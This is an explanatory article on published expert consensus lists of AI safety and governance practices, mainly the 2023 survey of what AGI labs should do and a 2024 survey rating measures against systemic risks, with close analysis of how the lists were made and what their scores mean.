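# Published consensus lists of recommended AI safety and governance practices

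## What is a consensus list of AI safety practices, and how is one made?

A consensus list of AI safety practices is a published set of recommended actions for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Its publishers present it as agreed on, or at least carefully considered and supported, by people with relevant expertise. The recommendations are for AI companies, governments and research funders. The risks include large-scale social harm, criminal misuse and a loss of human control over AI systems that act on their own. Since 2023, researchers, scientific conferences and people at philanthropic funders have published such lists, mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

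A consensus list can help establish best practices by showing which practices already have broad support and which need more work. This was the aim of the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which asked 51 experts what AI companies should do. The paper also sets out a simple model of how a safety measure becomes law. Companies first experiment with different measures, and best practices emerge. Standards bodies then draw on those practices to write technical standards, which legislators write into law. According to the paper, these steps often happen in parallel. For example, European standards bodies were already drafting risk-management standards for the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal.

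An item on a consensus list records that certain people favour an action, which is weaker than evidence that the action works. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, had 76 experts rate 27 safety measures and still named empirical evidence of effectiveness as a task for future research. A consensus list also differs from a review of the evidence such as the *International AI Safety Report*, in which independent experts collect what scientists know about AI and its risks. That report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's notice of the 2026 edition (2025, updated 2026).

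### Five common practices

A risk assessment is a study of how severe a potential harm could be and how likely it is. A pre-deployment risk assessment takes place before a company releases a model. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to make a weapon. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to a model or a company examines it and gives a judgement. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines red teaming as the work of dedicated people who actively look for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse. In incident reporting, companies tell the authorities, and sometimes each other, about accidents and near misses.

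These practices overlap. An auditor may bring in a red team, and a capability evaluation is normally one input to a risk assessment. But the evaluation and the assessment measure different things. A model that can help with a cyberattack may still add little risk if defenders have already fixed the vulnerabilities it would find. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) stresses this difference. It also warns that a test can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that failed in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting.

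### Four ways to make a list

The word "consensus" covers several procedures, and what it means to agree depends on which one the makers used.

Researchers can write a set of statements and ask experts to score each one. The experts don't endorse the list as a whole, and readers can see which items scored well and which scored badly. The researchers decide what to leave out before any expert answers. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues drew their 50 statements from companies' existing practices, company announcements, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 more practices, which nobody scored. Uuk and colleagues began with a literature review and, by their own account, their subjective judgement. Fifteen people rated an earlier selection of 37 measures before a workshop in June 2024, and the main survey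 included 27 measures.

The wording of questions can also influence the answers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about thresholds, which are points set in advance beyond which a developer must take further action. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and the team concedes that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. Vague wording can also raise agreement. The 2023 team suspected that its abstract statements had done so, and called this "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details later. That seems fair if people treat the list as a starting point, but less fair if they cite the same score to support a particular rule that the respondents never saw.

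A second method is for the organisers of a conference to circulate a draft and revise it until the participants accept it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities, was made this way. A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft, sent it to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The organisers describe the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus" and mention no vote. Agreement here seems to mean that nobody objected strongly enough to change the text further. The drafters can leave an item out at the start, and a determined objector can presumably get one weakened or removed later. Readers of the published version can't tell when either has happened. The contributors also speak as individuals, so listing a company's employee as a contributor does not commit the company. Singapore's AI Safety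 Institute (2025) calls the text a "living document", and a second conference produced a new edition in 2026.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a forerunner of these lists in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Each of its 23 AI principles had the support of at least 90% of the participants in a conference at Asilomar, California. Under such a rule, slightly more than 10% of participants can block any item. Even when a principle has 90% support, people can disagree about what it implies. One principle advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld said that of course he agreed with it, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

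Authors can also write a paper or a statement and put their names to it. All of them agree with the text because anyone who could not accept it is left off the list. Bengio and colleagues, 25 authors in all, call theirs a "short consensus paper", and in the same abstract they note "a lack of consensus" in the wider field about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. The lead authors choose the items, and a co-author who threatens to withdraw may be able to force one out, but nobody can sign only part of the paper. Each of the 25 therefore signed both the demand that major technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and the much milder demand that regulators require incident reporting.

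Lists from funders often rest on the judgement of one person or a small team. Muehlhauser (2023) wrote *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* as an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but called the ideas "my own tentative opinions", not those of his employer. He added that many experts support each of the 12 ideas and many oppose it. This is a consensus list only in the loosest sense, that of considered backing, because the backing is his own and he alone decided what to leave out. However, he names several ideas he left out on purpose, including a national research cloud and new global institutions, and explains why, which few list makers do.

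Lists like Muehlhauser's are based on the idea of a robustly good action, one that people expect to help under most plausible views of how AI will develop. Subsidies for American chip factories do not seem robust by this test. Muehlhauser had weakly favoured them a year earlier but now weakly expected them to do net harm, since they might bring powerful AI sooner.

### How to read a survey score

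In both the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey, experts answered on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers scored the answers from -2 to 2, with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". A statement's mean agreement, written M, is the average of its scores.

An invented example shows what M can hide. Ten experts rate two statements.

- All ten "somewhat agree" with the first statement. M is (10 × 1) / 10 = 1.0, and 100% of the experts agree.
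- Seven "strongly agree" with the second, one is neutral and two "strongly disagree". M is (7 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 2 × -2) / 10 = 1.0, and 70% agree.

The means are identical, but everyone mildly agrees with the first statement, while a majority strongly agrees with the second and two people strongly disagree. If those two had answered "I don't know" instead, M for the second statement would rise to 14 / 8 = 1.75, because the 2023 team excluded such answers when it calculated means. The share of experts who agree would stay at 70%. It helps to read M alongside the percentages and the number of people who had no opinion.

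The 2023 survey used a purposive sample, meaning that respondents were chosen for their expertise and not at random. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people, judging expertise by publications and by positions at relevant organisations, and also considering availability. They concede that the selection probably leaned towards experts they knew, but argue that the field was small and that the 92 made up a large part of its leading figures. That may well be true of specialists in the risks of advanced AI, but the argument does not extend to engineers in neighbouring fields such as aviation or nuclear safety, whom they suggest including next time. A figure of 70% from this survey therefore describes the people who answered, and can be applied to AI experts in general only if the people invited were representative of them.

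### Company practices, government policies and research topics

The items on these lists are of three kinds, and the same idea can appear as any of them. Take the third-party audit.

Third-party auditing can be recommended as a company practice, which developers should adopt voluntarily. *New Survey*, in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarize their results and give the full wording of their questions, includes the statement that AGI labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". (The survey uses "AGI lab" for a company whose stated goal is to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and also includes Microsoft and Meta.) Auditing can also be recommended as a government policy, which would make it mandatory. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to give external auditors on-site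 and comprehensive access from the start of a model's development. As a research topic, auditing appears in *The Singapore Consensus*, which has an entry for secure infrastructure that would let outsiders examine a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property or making the model easier to steal.

Someone could accept one of these and reject the other two. An engineer may think that every careful company should pay for an audit but that a legal duty would only produce compliance on paper. A scientist may want more research on audits because today's audits establish too little to base a law on. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI auditing as a developing but still immature field, and calls itself a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". Agreement that a practice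 deserves research is therefore not agreement that anybody should have to adopt it, and can even be a sign that the practice is not ready.

An expert can support a practice for companies without supporting a law that requires it. Experts in the 2023 survey answered questions about what companies should do, but none about whether governments should compel them to do it. Uuk and colleagues came closer to the legal question by asking experts whether each measure would reduce risk if the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it. But an expert could believe that it would and still think the measure's drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

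### The main lists by date

Opinions about AI go out of date quickly, and those in a list can be months older than its publication date. The experts in the thresholds survey answered in September and October 2024, about ten months before publication. Those in the 2023 survey answered between 26 April and 8 May of that year.

| Published | List | How its makers established agreement | Kind of item |
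|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles | Revised draft, then a 90% vote | General principles |
| April 2023 | Muehlhauser | One person's judgement | US government policies |
| 2023 | Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues | Survey, 51 respondents | Company practices |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | 25 authors signed | All three kinds |
| November 2024 | Uuk and colleagues | Survey, 76 respondents | Company practices, on the assumption that the law requires them |
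| May 2025 | *The Singapore Consensus* | Conference draft with rounds of feedback | Research topics |
| August 2025 | Schuett, Choi and colleagues | Survey, 166 respondents | Company practices and government policies on thresholds |
| July 2026 | Singapore AISI | Conference draft with rounds of feedback | Research topics, with a companion report on practices for AI agents |

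## What did experts say AGI labs should do in the 2023 survey?

On average, the 51 experts surveyed agreed with all 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Support was strongest for assessing risks before deployment (putting a model to use), testing for dangerous capabilities and commissioning third-party audits. It was weakest for notifying other labs before deploying powerful models, the only statement that a majority did not support. Seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey and published the results in May 2023 in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*.

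### How the survey worked

The team first chose sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society, and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms. It then chose organisations in each sector and people in each organisation, and added some experts from elsewhere. Of the 92 people invited, 51 (55.4%) responded. Twenty-five worked at an AGI lab, 13 in academia, and 13 at think tanks or nonprofit organisations, which the team grouped as civil society. No respondent named government as their sector.

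About half of the experts who said what AGI labs should do worked at one (25 of 51, or 49%). The paper's figure is 43.9% because respondents could name more than one sector, and the 25 are counted as a share of all 57 answers. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Of these, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI, though the 18 unnamed respondents may include OpenAI employees.

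Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement. The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50 and 22 seconds for someone who answered only the compulsory ones. While the survey was open, the team also held a one-hour online workshop for the people it had invited to take part. The team reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the survey, so some of them may have answered after discussing the subject with each other and the team.

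### The highest and lowest scores

Mean agreement (M) across the 50 statements was 1.39, where 1 is "somewhat agree" and 2 is "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of those who answered a statement agreed with it. The experts disagreed in 103 of their 2,285 ratings (4.5%). On 28 statements, more than half of the respondents chose "strongly agree".

The table shows the seven statements with the largest share of agreement, then the five with the lowest M.

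| AGI labs should ... | M | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| put safety restrictions on powerful models | 1.80 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 51 |
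| commission external red teams | 1.76 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| monitor deployed systems and their uses | 1.75 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| review research for potential harms before publishing it | 1.69 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 17.6% | 51 |
| notify people a model will harm, before deployment | 0.89 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 38.9% | 36 |
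| let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 0.72 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 39 |
| not deploy models far more capable than any existing ones | 0.64 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% | 37 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.7% | 38 |

In the abstract, the team names five practices that 98% of respondents supported, but the results section lists seven. Both are right. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each of the seven, and the abstract gives the five with the highest M as examples. The cut-off is very fine. If we add up the individual scores, red teaming has 90 points and monitoring has 89. One person moving from "somewhat" to "strongly agree" on monitoring would have produced a tie for fifth place. (The paper contains another 98%, which is easy to confuse with this one: a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, or 98% of them.)

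Small differences in M generally mean little. For example, the standard error for red teaming is 0.09, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.58 to 1.94, and the scores of all 16 top-ranked statements fall within that range. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be noise of this kind.

Few experts opposed notifying other labs, but the statement fell short of a majority because so many had no view either way. Of the 38 people who answered this optional statement, 13.2% (five) disagreed, 28.9% (11) were neutral and 15.8% (six) didn't know, which leaves 42.1% (16) in favour. Without the six who didn't know, support was 16 of 32, or exactly half.

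### Results in eight areas

The team sorted the statements into eight areas after the survey, to make the results easier to read.

The experts wanted labs developing models to use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques (1.75), which are methods for making a model behave as intended. They also wanted labs to have a significant fraction of staff work on safety and alignment instead of capabilities (1.69), and to pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.61). Support was lower for increasing the computing power of the largest training runs only gradually (1.16) and for registering large runs with "an appropriate state actor" (1.06). The team deliberately did not specify which state actor, and guesses that this made respondents hesitate.

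Nearly all respondents favoured some safety restrictions on deployed models, such as limits on who can use them or whether they can access the internet. Specific ways of releasing a model got less support. Releasing it in stages to a growing number of users scored 1.33. Releasing it only through an API, which lets customers use a model without holding a copy, scored 1.19, even though the statement was only that labs should "strongly consider" doing so. The statement that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that this is safe scored 1.25. Respondents were more divided on this than on most statements, with 57% strongly agreeing and 14% disagreeing.

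The four post-deployment practices are monitoring, continued tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, and an emergency plan that might include switching a system off. All four scored between 1.65 and 1.75.

On risk management, the experts supported risk assessments more strongly than the company structures that would oversee them. Risk assessments before deployment (1.90) and before training (1.65) scored higher than a board risk committee (1.39), a chief risk officer (1.38) and an internal audit team that reports to the board (1.29). An enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for handling all kinds of risk, scored only 1.00, and 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know". The team suspects that many respondents had never heard of such frameworks and concedes that it should have explained them better.

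External scrutiny practices include some of the most popular and one of the least popular. Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, scored 1.50, below audits and red teams. Third-party audits of a lab's governance scored 1.34, and model access for independent researchers scored 1.22. Scrutiny by other labs' researchers scored only 0.72.

Support for information security was steadier. All six statements in this area scored at least 1.40, and 88% of respondents agreed that a lab's security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. That demanding standard scored higher than avoiding hype when releasing a model (1.18).

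Scores varied most among the communication statements, from 1.69 for internal review before publication to 0.44 for notifying other labs. The experts strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs (1.72), but were much less keen on labs telling the same two groups in advance that a powerful model was coming. The low scores for notification therefore do not seem to come from a general dislike of sharing information. The eighth area, "other", has a single statement, on background checks for directors, senior executives and key employees (1.33).

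### Did people at AGI labs answer differently?

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AGI labs agreed more strongly overall with the proposed practices (M = 1.54) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36). They add that the experts closest to the technology seem to agree most.

The score tables in the paper's appendix do not support the claim that lab staff were the most enthusiastic. Averaging each group's mean scores across the 50 statements gives 1.42 for lab respondents, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics level with the labs rather than far below them. The team does not explain the discrepancy, and outsiders can't resolve it because the team withheld the data on respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity. The significance test is also a problem because it compared individual ratings rather than people, and one person's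 50 ratings are not independent of each other. It seems best not to rely on this finding.

On single statements, the team found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Some of the gaps are nevertheless wide.

| AGI labs should ... | AGI labs (M) | Academia (M) | Civil society (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
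| register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| give independent researchers access to models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| notify people a model will harm | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Respondents from AGI labs were less supportive than other respondents of measures that would stop their work or involve the government. Self-interest could explain this, as could experience of how hard such measures are to carry out. But self-interest would not explain why lab respondents were also the most willing to let researchers from rival labs inspect their models.

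These gaps may also be mostly due to chance. The team warns that significance tests on groups of this size "can be capricious" and may miss real differences. It lists 13 people each in the academic and civil society groups in the text, but 11 in the score table. Fewer still responded to the optional statements, and only 12 people from the two groups combined gave a usable answer on scrutiny by other labs. In a group of six, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the mean by 0.67.

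The team found no significant differences between men's and women's answers. It also looked for clusters of respondents who answered similarly, but the clusters overlapped heavily. The respondents therefore showed no sign of splitting into opposing groups, though 51 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

### The choice of experts

The survey invited 92 people, and 41 did not respond. If all 41 had disagreed with a statement that 50 of the 51 respondents supported, 50 of 92 people, or about 54%, would still support it. If all 41 had agreed, the figure would be 91 of 92, or 99%. Each of the seven top statements would therefore keep its majority even in the worst case.

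In the same worst case, most of the statements would lose their majority. A majority of the 92 people requires at least 47 supporters, and only 16 of the 50 statements have that many, including incident reporting, pausing the development of dangerous models and staged deployment. None of the optional statements could reach 47, since at most 39 people answered any of them. The worst case is very unlikely, because people ignore surveys for many reasons and presumably few AI safety experts are firmly against red teaming. If the 41 people who didn't respond had split evenly on a top statement, about 77% of the 92 would support it.

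This calculation covers only the people on the invitation list, which leaned towards specialists in AGI safety and probably towards experts the team knew. One named respondent, Robert Trager, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI himself. People who choose to work on AGI risks are more likely than other AI experts to think labs should take many precautions.

In 2025 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) report in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* that both evaluators thought highly of the survey but had reservations about how respondents were selected. The first evaluator's main worry was that safety-minded respondents were over-represented. The abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*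 (2025) mistakenly refers to support across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society", although no respondent named government as their sector.

The second evaluator questioned the choice of statements. The team took some of them from what labs already did or planned to do, then surveyed many lab employees, who might naturally approve of their own labs' practices. The top three statements fit this concern, since the team cites risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations as existing lab practices and third-party model audits as a planned one. However, academics and people from civil society gave these three almost the same scores as lab respondents did, between 1.82 and 1.91. Lab practice may help explain why the three statements were on the list, but it probably doesn't explain why all three groups supported them.

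### The effect of abstract wording

The statements are short and general. For example, the one on audits doesn't specify who the auditor is, what access they get, or what happens if a model fails. The survey team thinks more exact statements would probably have received less agreement.

The survey cannot directly measure whether specific wording lowers support, because nobody saw both an abstract and a specific version of the same statement. But some statements come close. Nobody disagreed that labs should assess risks before deploying powerful models, and mean agreement was 1.90. Seven of 51 people disagreed that labs should repeat the assessment after any significant update to a deployed model, and mean agreement was 1.14. It was 0.97 for assessing risks before using a model internally, for instance to write code. Support for the same practice was lower when a statement spelled out when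 labs would have to do it. Part of the difference may be because the more specific statements would also require more work.

Political scientists have found a similar pattern. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, surveyed people in the American cities of Tallahassee and Ann Arbor about democratic ideals. According to *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, respondents widely agreed on the abstract principles, across differences of education, income and party. The consensus disappeared when they were asked about concrete applications of the same principles. The effect could be weaker among AI specialists answering questions about their own field, since they may have thought harder about the details than those respondents had.

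General wording can also lower agreement. The team attributes the lower scores for staged deployment, API-only access and the limit on open-sourcing to it, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Respondents could interpret a goal like "appropriate safety restrictions" as they liked, but "deploy in stages" is a method, and anyone who could think of a case where it was wrong had a reason not to agree fully.

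The team defends its abstract wording by saying that others can work out the details later, but this fits poorly with some of the paper's own advice. The team suggests that people drafting regulations could use the findings to decide which provisions to include, such as a requirement to audit powerful systems before deployment. A legislator who did so would have to settle the details that the respondents never considered. In the 2025 thresholds survey, another team led by Schuett asked about more specific rules.

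### Timing, reasons and costs

None of the statements included a timeframe. The team notes that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now or within two years, and others as meaning within five years or when AGI is near. Two people could therefore both "strongly agree" that labs need security on a par with intelligence agencies, even if one wanted it in 2023 and the other saw no hurry.

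The survey also did not ask for reasons, so we can't tell whether the people who were neutral about notifying other labs thought the idea useless, impractical or illegal. Workshop participants listed several obstacles to the spread of best practices, including antitrust law, which can make cooperation between competitors risky. They also listed liability, since a lab that documents a risk creates evidence that others could use against it in court, and the fear that a less responsible rival would get ahead. Antitrust worries would fit the low score for notifying other labs, but this is only a guess.

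Respondents did not have to rank the practices or weigh them against their drawbacks. Someone could strongly agree with all 50, which would be of little help to a lab that could introduce only ten of them next year. M measures how strongly people agreed with a statement, not how urgent or useful they thought the practice was. The first evaluator for The Unjournal made the same criticism, noting that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle", and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product's release. They might well do so for some practices, but the survey does not show which ones.

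The paper says its findings suggest that labs need to improve their risk management. Its evaluators found it difficult to see how this follows from the results, because the survey asked what labs should do, not what they were doing. The evidence for a gap in labs' risk management in 2023 comes from the team's separate search of public information, which found no sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

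### The practices respondents added

Respondents suggested 50 extra practices. Two of these are the same idea, that labs should build realistic models of catastrophic risk, and the survey team acknowledges that some others are variations on its own statements.

Many suggestions concerned the public, who are hardly mentioned in the original 50 statements. Respondents wanted labs to take part in citizens' assemblies, to involve civil society in deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and to set up ways for affected communities to give feedback. Other suggestions were that labs should disclose where their training data comes from, the labour practices behind it, and the environmental costs of their systems.

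A second large group deals with how a company is run. Labs should protect whistleblowers, encourage internal criticism and have a board with expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put benefits for society above profit. Several respondents brought up the balance between profit and the good of society. An internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause were the only ideas that more than one person suggested in the same form. Under a "merge and assist" clause, a lab promises to stop competing with another project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead.

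Some of the technical proposals went further than anything on the original list. They included capping the size of models and tracking how well a lab's models can automate AI research. One respondent wanted labs to set "red lines" for their work in advance, and another wanted them to keep the option of abandoning AGI for narrower systems if AGI could not be built safely. Another suggestion was to limit the harm that could arise if AI systems turned out to be sentient.

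Only one or two people are recorded as supporting each suggestion. But a practice's absence from the main list is not evidence that experts rejected it. Whistleblower protection is missing because the survey team did not include it, and it might have scored as well as red teaming.

### Has anyone repeated the survey?

Nobody appears to have put the 50 statements to a new sample, even though AI models have changed enormously since May 2023. The survey team recommended a larger survey that would use a more systematic sample, include the extra practices, and ask people for their reasons. In 2025, The Unjournal also called for a similar survey with more careful sampling and question design.

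Later surveys have asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked in 2024 whether measures would reduce particular risks, and the thresholds survey asked at what points labs should act. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers research priorities for AI reliability and security, not company practices.

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had 272 experts rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which people see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, that number fell to five. This suggests that experts expect safety measures to help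 a good deal, but they judged the measures as one package, so their answers don't show which of the practices from 2023 belong in it.

The 2023 team also wanted surveys of the public. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a large majority in a US poll supported requiring AI companies' models to meet independent safety benchmarks. That question was about legal requirements, which the experts in 2023 were not asked about.

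## Which measures do experts think would reduce particular risks?

The 2023 survey recorded which practices experts endorsed. In 2024 Uuk and colleagues asked experts which measures they expected to work, and against which risks. The answers to these questions can differ. An expert may think that a company should warn people before it releases a model that will hurt them, because they have a right to know, and still doubt that the warning would protect anyone. An expert may also be sure that a measure works but oppose it because it costs too much or gives the government too much power.

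A majority of the experts surveyed expected most of the 27 measures on the list to help. Incident reporting, pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party audits scored well against every risk in the survey, while support for many other measures depended heavily on the risk.

### How the 2024 survey worked

The four risks come from the EU's AI Act, which calls large-scale dangers like these systemic risks. General-purpose AI models could disrupt critical sectors, damage democratic processes, increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and spread harmful bias and discrimination. The team contacted 303 experts, and 76 (25%) responded. Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, 14 in bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and eight in critical infrastructure.

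The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk if the developers of large general-purpose models adopted it. They could also answer "I don't know", or that the measure was not yet technically feasible. Each score in this section is the share of all 76 experts who agreed somewhat or strongly, so "I don't know" answers lower the score. Everyone rated all four risks, so the scores for CBRN risks mostly come from people who specialise in something else.

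The experts also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and wrote about 120 pages of comments. The team used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help find patterns in the comments, and checked its summaries by hand.

The list had already gone through two rounds of selection, the literature review and the trial rating of 37 measures. In the review, the researchers looked for measures that could plausibly reduce risk, including ones that experts had recommended before or that some companies already used. The experts were therefore likely to rate the list highly, so the differences between measures are more informative than the generally high scores.

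### The eight priority measures

Uuk and colleagues name eight priority measures, based on how many experts put a measure in their top ten and how strongly experts agreed that it would work. For each measure, the table shows the share of experts who expected it to reduce each risk and the share who put it in their top ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
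|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
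| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% | 45% |

Governance structures here include board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams. An intolerable risk threshold is a limit, set by a third party, that stops development or deployment as soon as a model crosses it. Whistleblower protection, which the 2023 team had left off its list, ranked third in the top-ten picks.

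A score of 91% means that 91% of the experts expected some effective reduction in the risk, not that the measure would remove 91% of it. Nobody asked them how large the reduction would be, so a measure that everyone expects to help a little could outscore one that most experts think would help a lot.

Experts who favoured incident reporting often compared it with aviation, where pilots and airlines report problems so that others can avoid them. The measure also covers near misses and security threats, which may help explain its high score for CBRN risks, where the first incident could be a disaster. Several experts stressed that near misses should count. One worried that recipients of the reports would get more information than they could handle.

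Experts commented favourably on audits and risk assessments, but with reservations. They liked that auditors come from outside the company, and many wanted red teaming to be part of the audit. However, they pointed out that there were no standard methods for evaluating models, and some thought audits could miss long-term or complex harms. Several feared that a company's own staff would be biased towards releasing the model when assessing its risks.

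The cutoff for the priority list is somewhat arbitrary, so a measure's absence from the list is weak evidence against it. Uuk and colleagues note that more than 40% of experts put each of the eight listed measures in their top ten, and that more than half expected each to work against every risk. Both are also true of two measures left off the list, staged deployment and investment in safety relative to capabilities. Each of these was in the top ten of 31 experts, compared with 32 for filtering, which made the list. Giving vetted outside researchers advanced access to models scored between 66% and 82%, on average better than five of the eight, but only 39% of experts put it in their top ten.

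AI safety specialists and other experts also differed in their top-ten picks. Only two of the 29 AI safety specialists chose risk assessments before a model's development, compared with 24 of the 47 other experts. Some respondents doubted that anyone could predict a model's specific risks before training it, and AI safety specialists may feel this doubt most strongly. The specialists were more likely to choose releasing powerful models in stages (17 of the 29, compared with 14 of the other 47). These groups are small, but the gap on risk assessments is unlikely to be due to chance.

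### How support varies by risk

Experts were most hopeful about CBRN risks, where a majority expected 24 of the 27 measures to help. The number was 23 for critical sectors, 20 for bias and only 16 for democratic processes.

Support for capability restrictions, which limit what a model can do, varied by risk. It was 75% for CBRN risks and 72% for critical sectors, but 49% for democratic processes and 33% for bias. This variation is plausible because a model that knows little about pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to make one, whereas a model needs no special ability to treat job applicants unfairly. Support for information security was also lower for bias (36%) than for CBRN risks (66%). Preventing theft could keep a model away from someone who would use it to build a weapon, but it would not stop the model's biases from doing harm.

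Data curation, the selection and cleaning of training data, scored 71% for CBRN risks and 66% for bias, but 51% for critical sectors and 41% for democratic processes. For bias, 47% of experts strongly agreed that it would work, the largest share for any measure.

Because of these differences, a list that recommends "strong information security" without naming the risks it would reduce could mislead readers. The 2023 respondents strongly supported security, but the 2024 respondents did not expect it to help much against bias. The two groups may not disagree, since the 2023 survey asked mostly about powerful models and AGI labs, and its respondents probably had theft and misuse in mind.

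### The lowest-rated measures

Three measures had weak support almost everywhere.

- Unlearning techniques try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. They scored 50% for CBRN risks, 37% for critical sectors, 26% for bias and 16% for democratic processes. Only 9% of experts put them in their top ten.
- Pre-registration of large training runs scored between 32% and 46%.
- Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, scored between 37% and 51%.

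Experts who commented on unlearning called it immature. A model's knowledge is interlinked, so it is hard to remove something as broad as bias, and users may be able to recover what the developer removed. But the low scores also reflect a lack of knowledge about unlearning. For each of the four risks, about a quarter or more of the experts answered "I don't know", and many of them seem to have had no opinion on whether it works.

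Safety drills did badly because experts found it hard to imagine a realistic drill for slow harms such as bias, though they thought drills could prepare a company for a sudden emergency. Support was 64% for critical sectors and 34% for bias.

Respondents also proposed their own measures, which nobody rated. Some wanted fines and liability for damages. Others suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for outside safety work, or full access to models' inner workings for government evaluators. One proposal was a government-run, lab-funded safety research organisation with the power to impose safeguards on models above a certain level of capability.

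### The assumption behind every answer

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that each measure was required by law, that there was a competent regulator, and that companies carried out the measure well. This separates whether a measure is sound from whether a particular government could make it work. A legislator who is deciding what to put in a law and can also fund the regulator might reasonably want that separation.

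But the assumption makes the scores optimistic. The team concedes that the scores may overestimate the practical effect of some measures, and several participants complained that their answers depended on significant "ifs". The scores are also of little use for judging voluntary adoption. For example, the 87% figure for audits against CBRN risks does not apply to a company that hires its own auditor, chooses what the auditor sees and keeps the report private.

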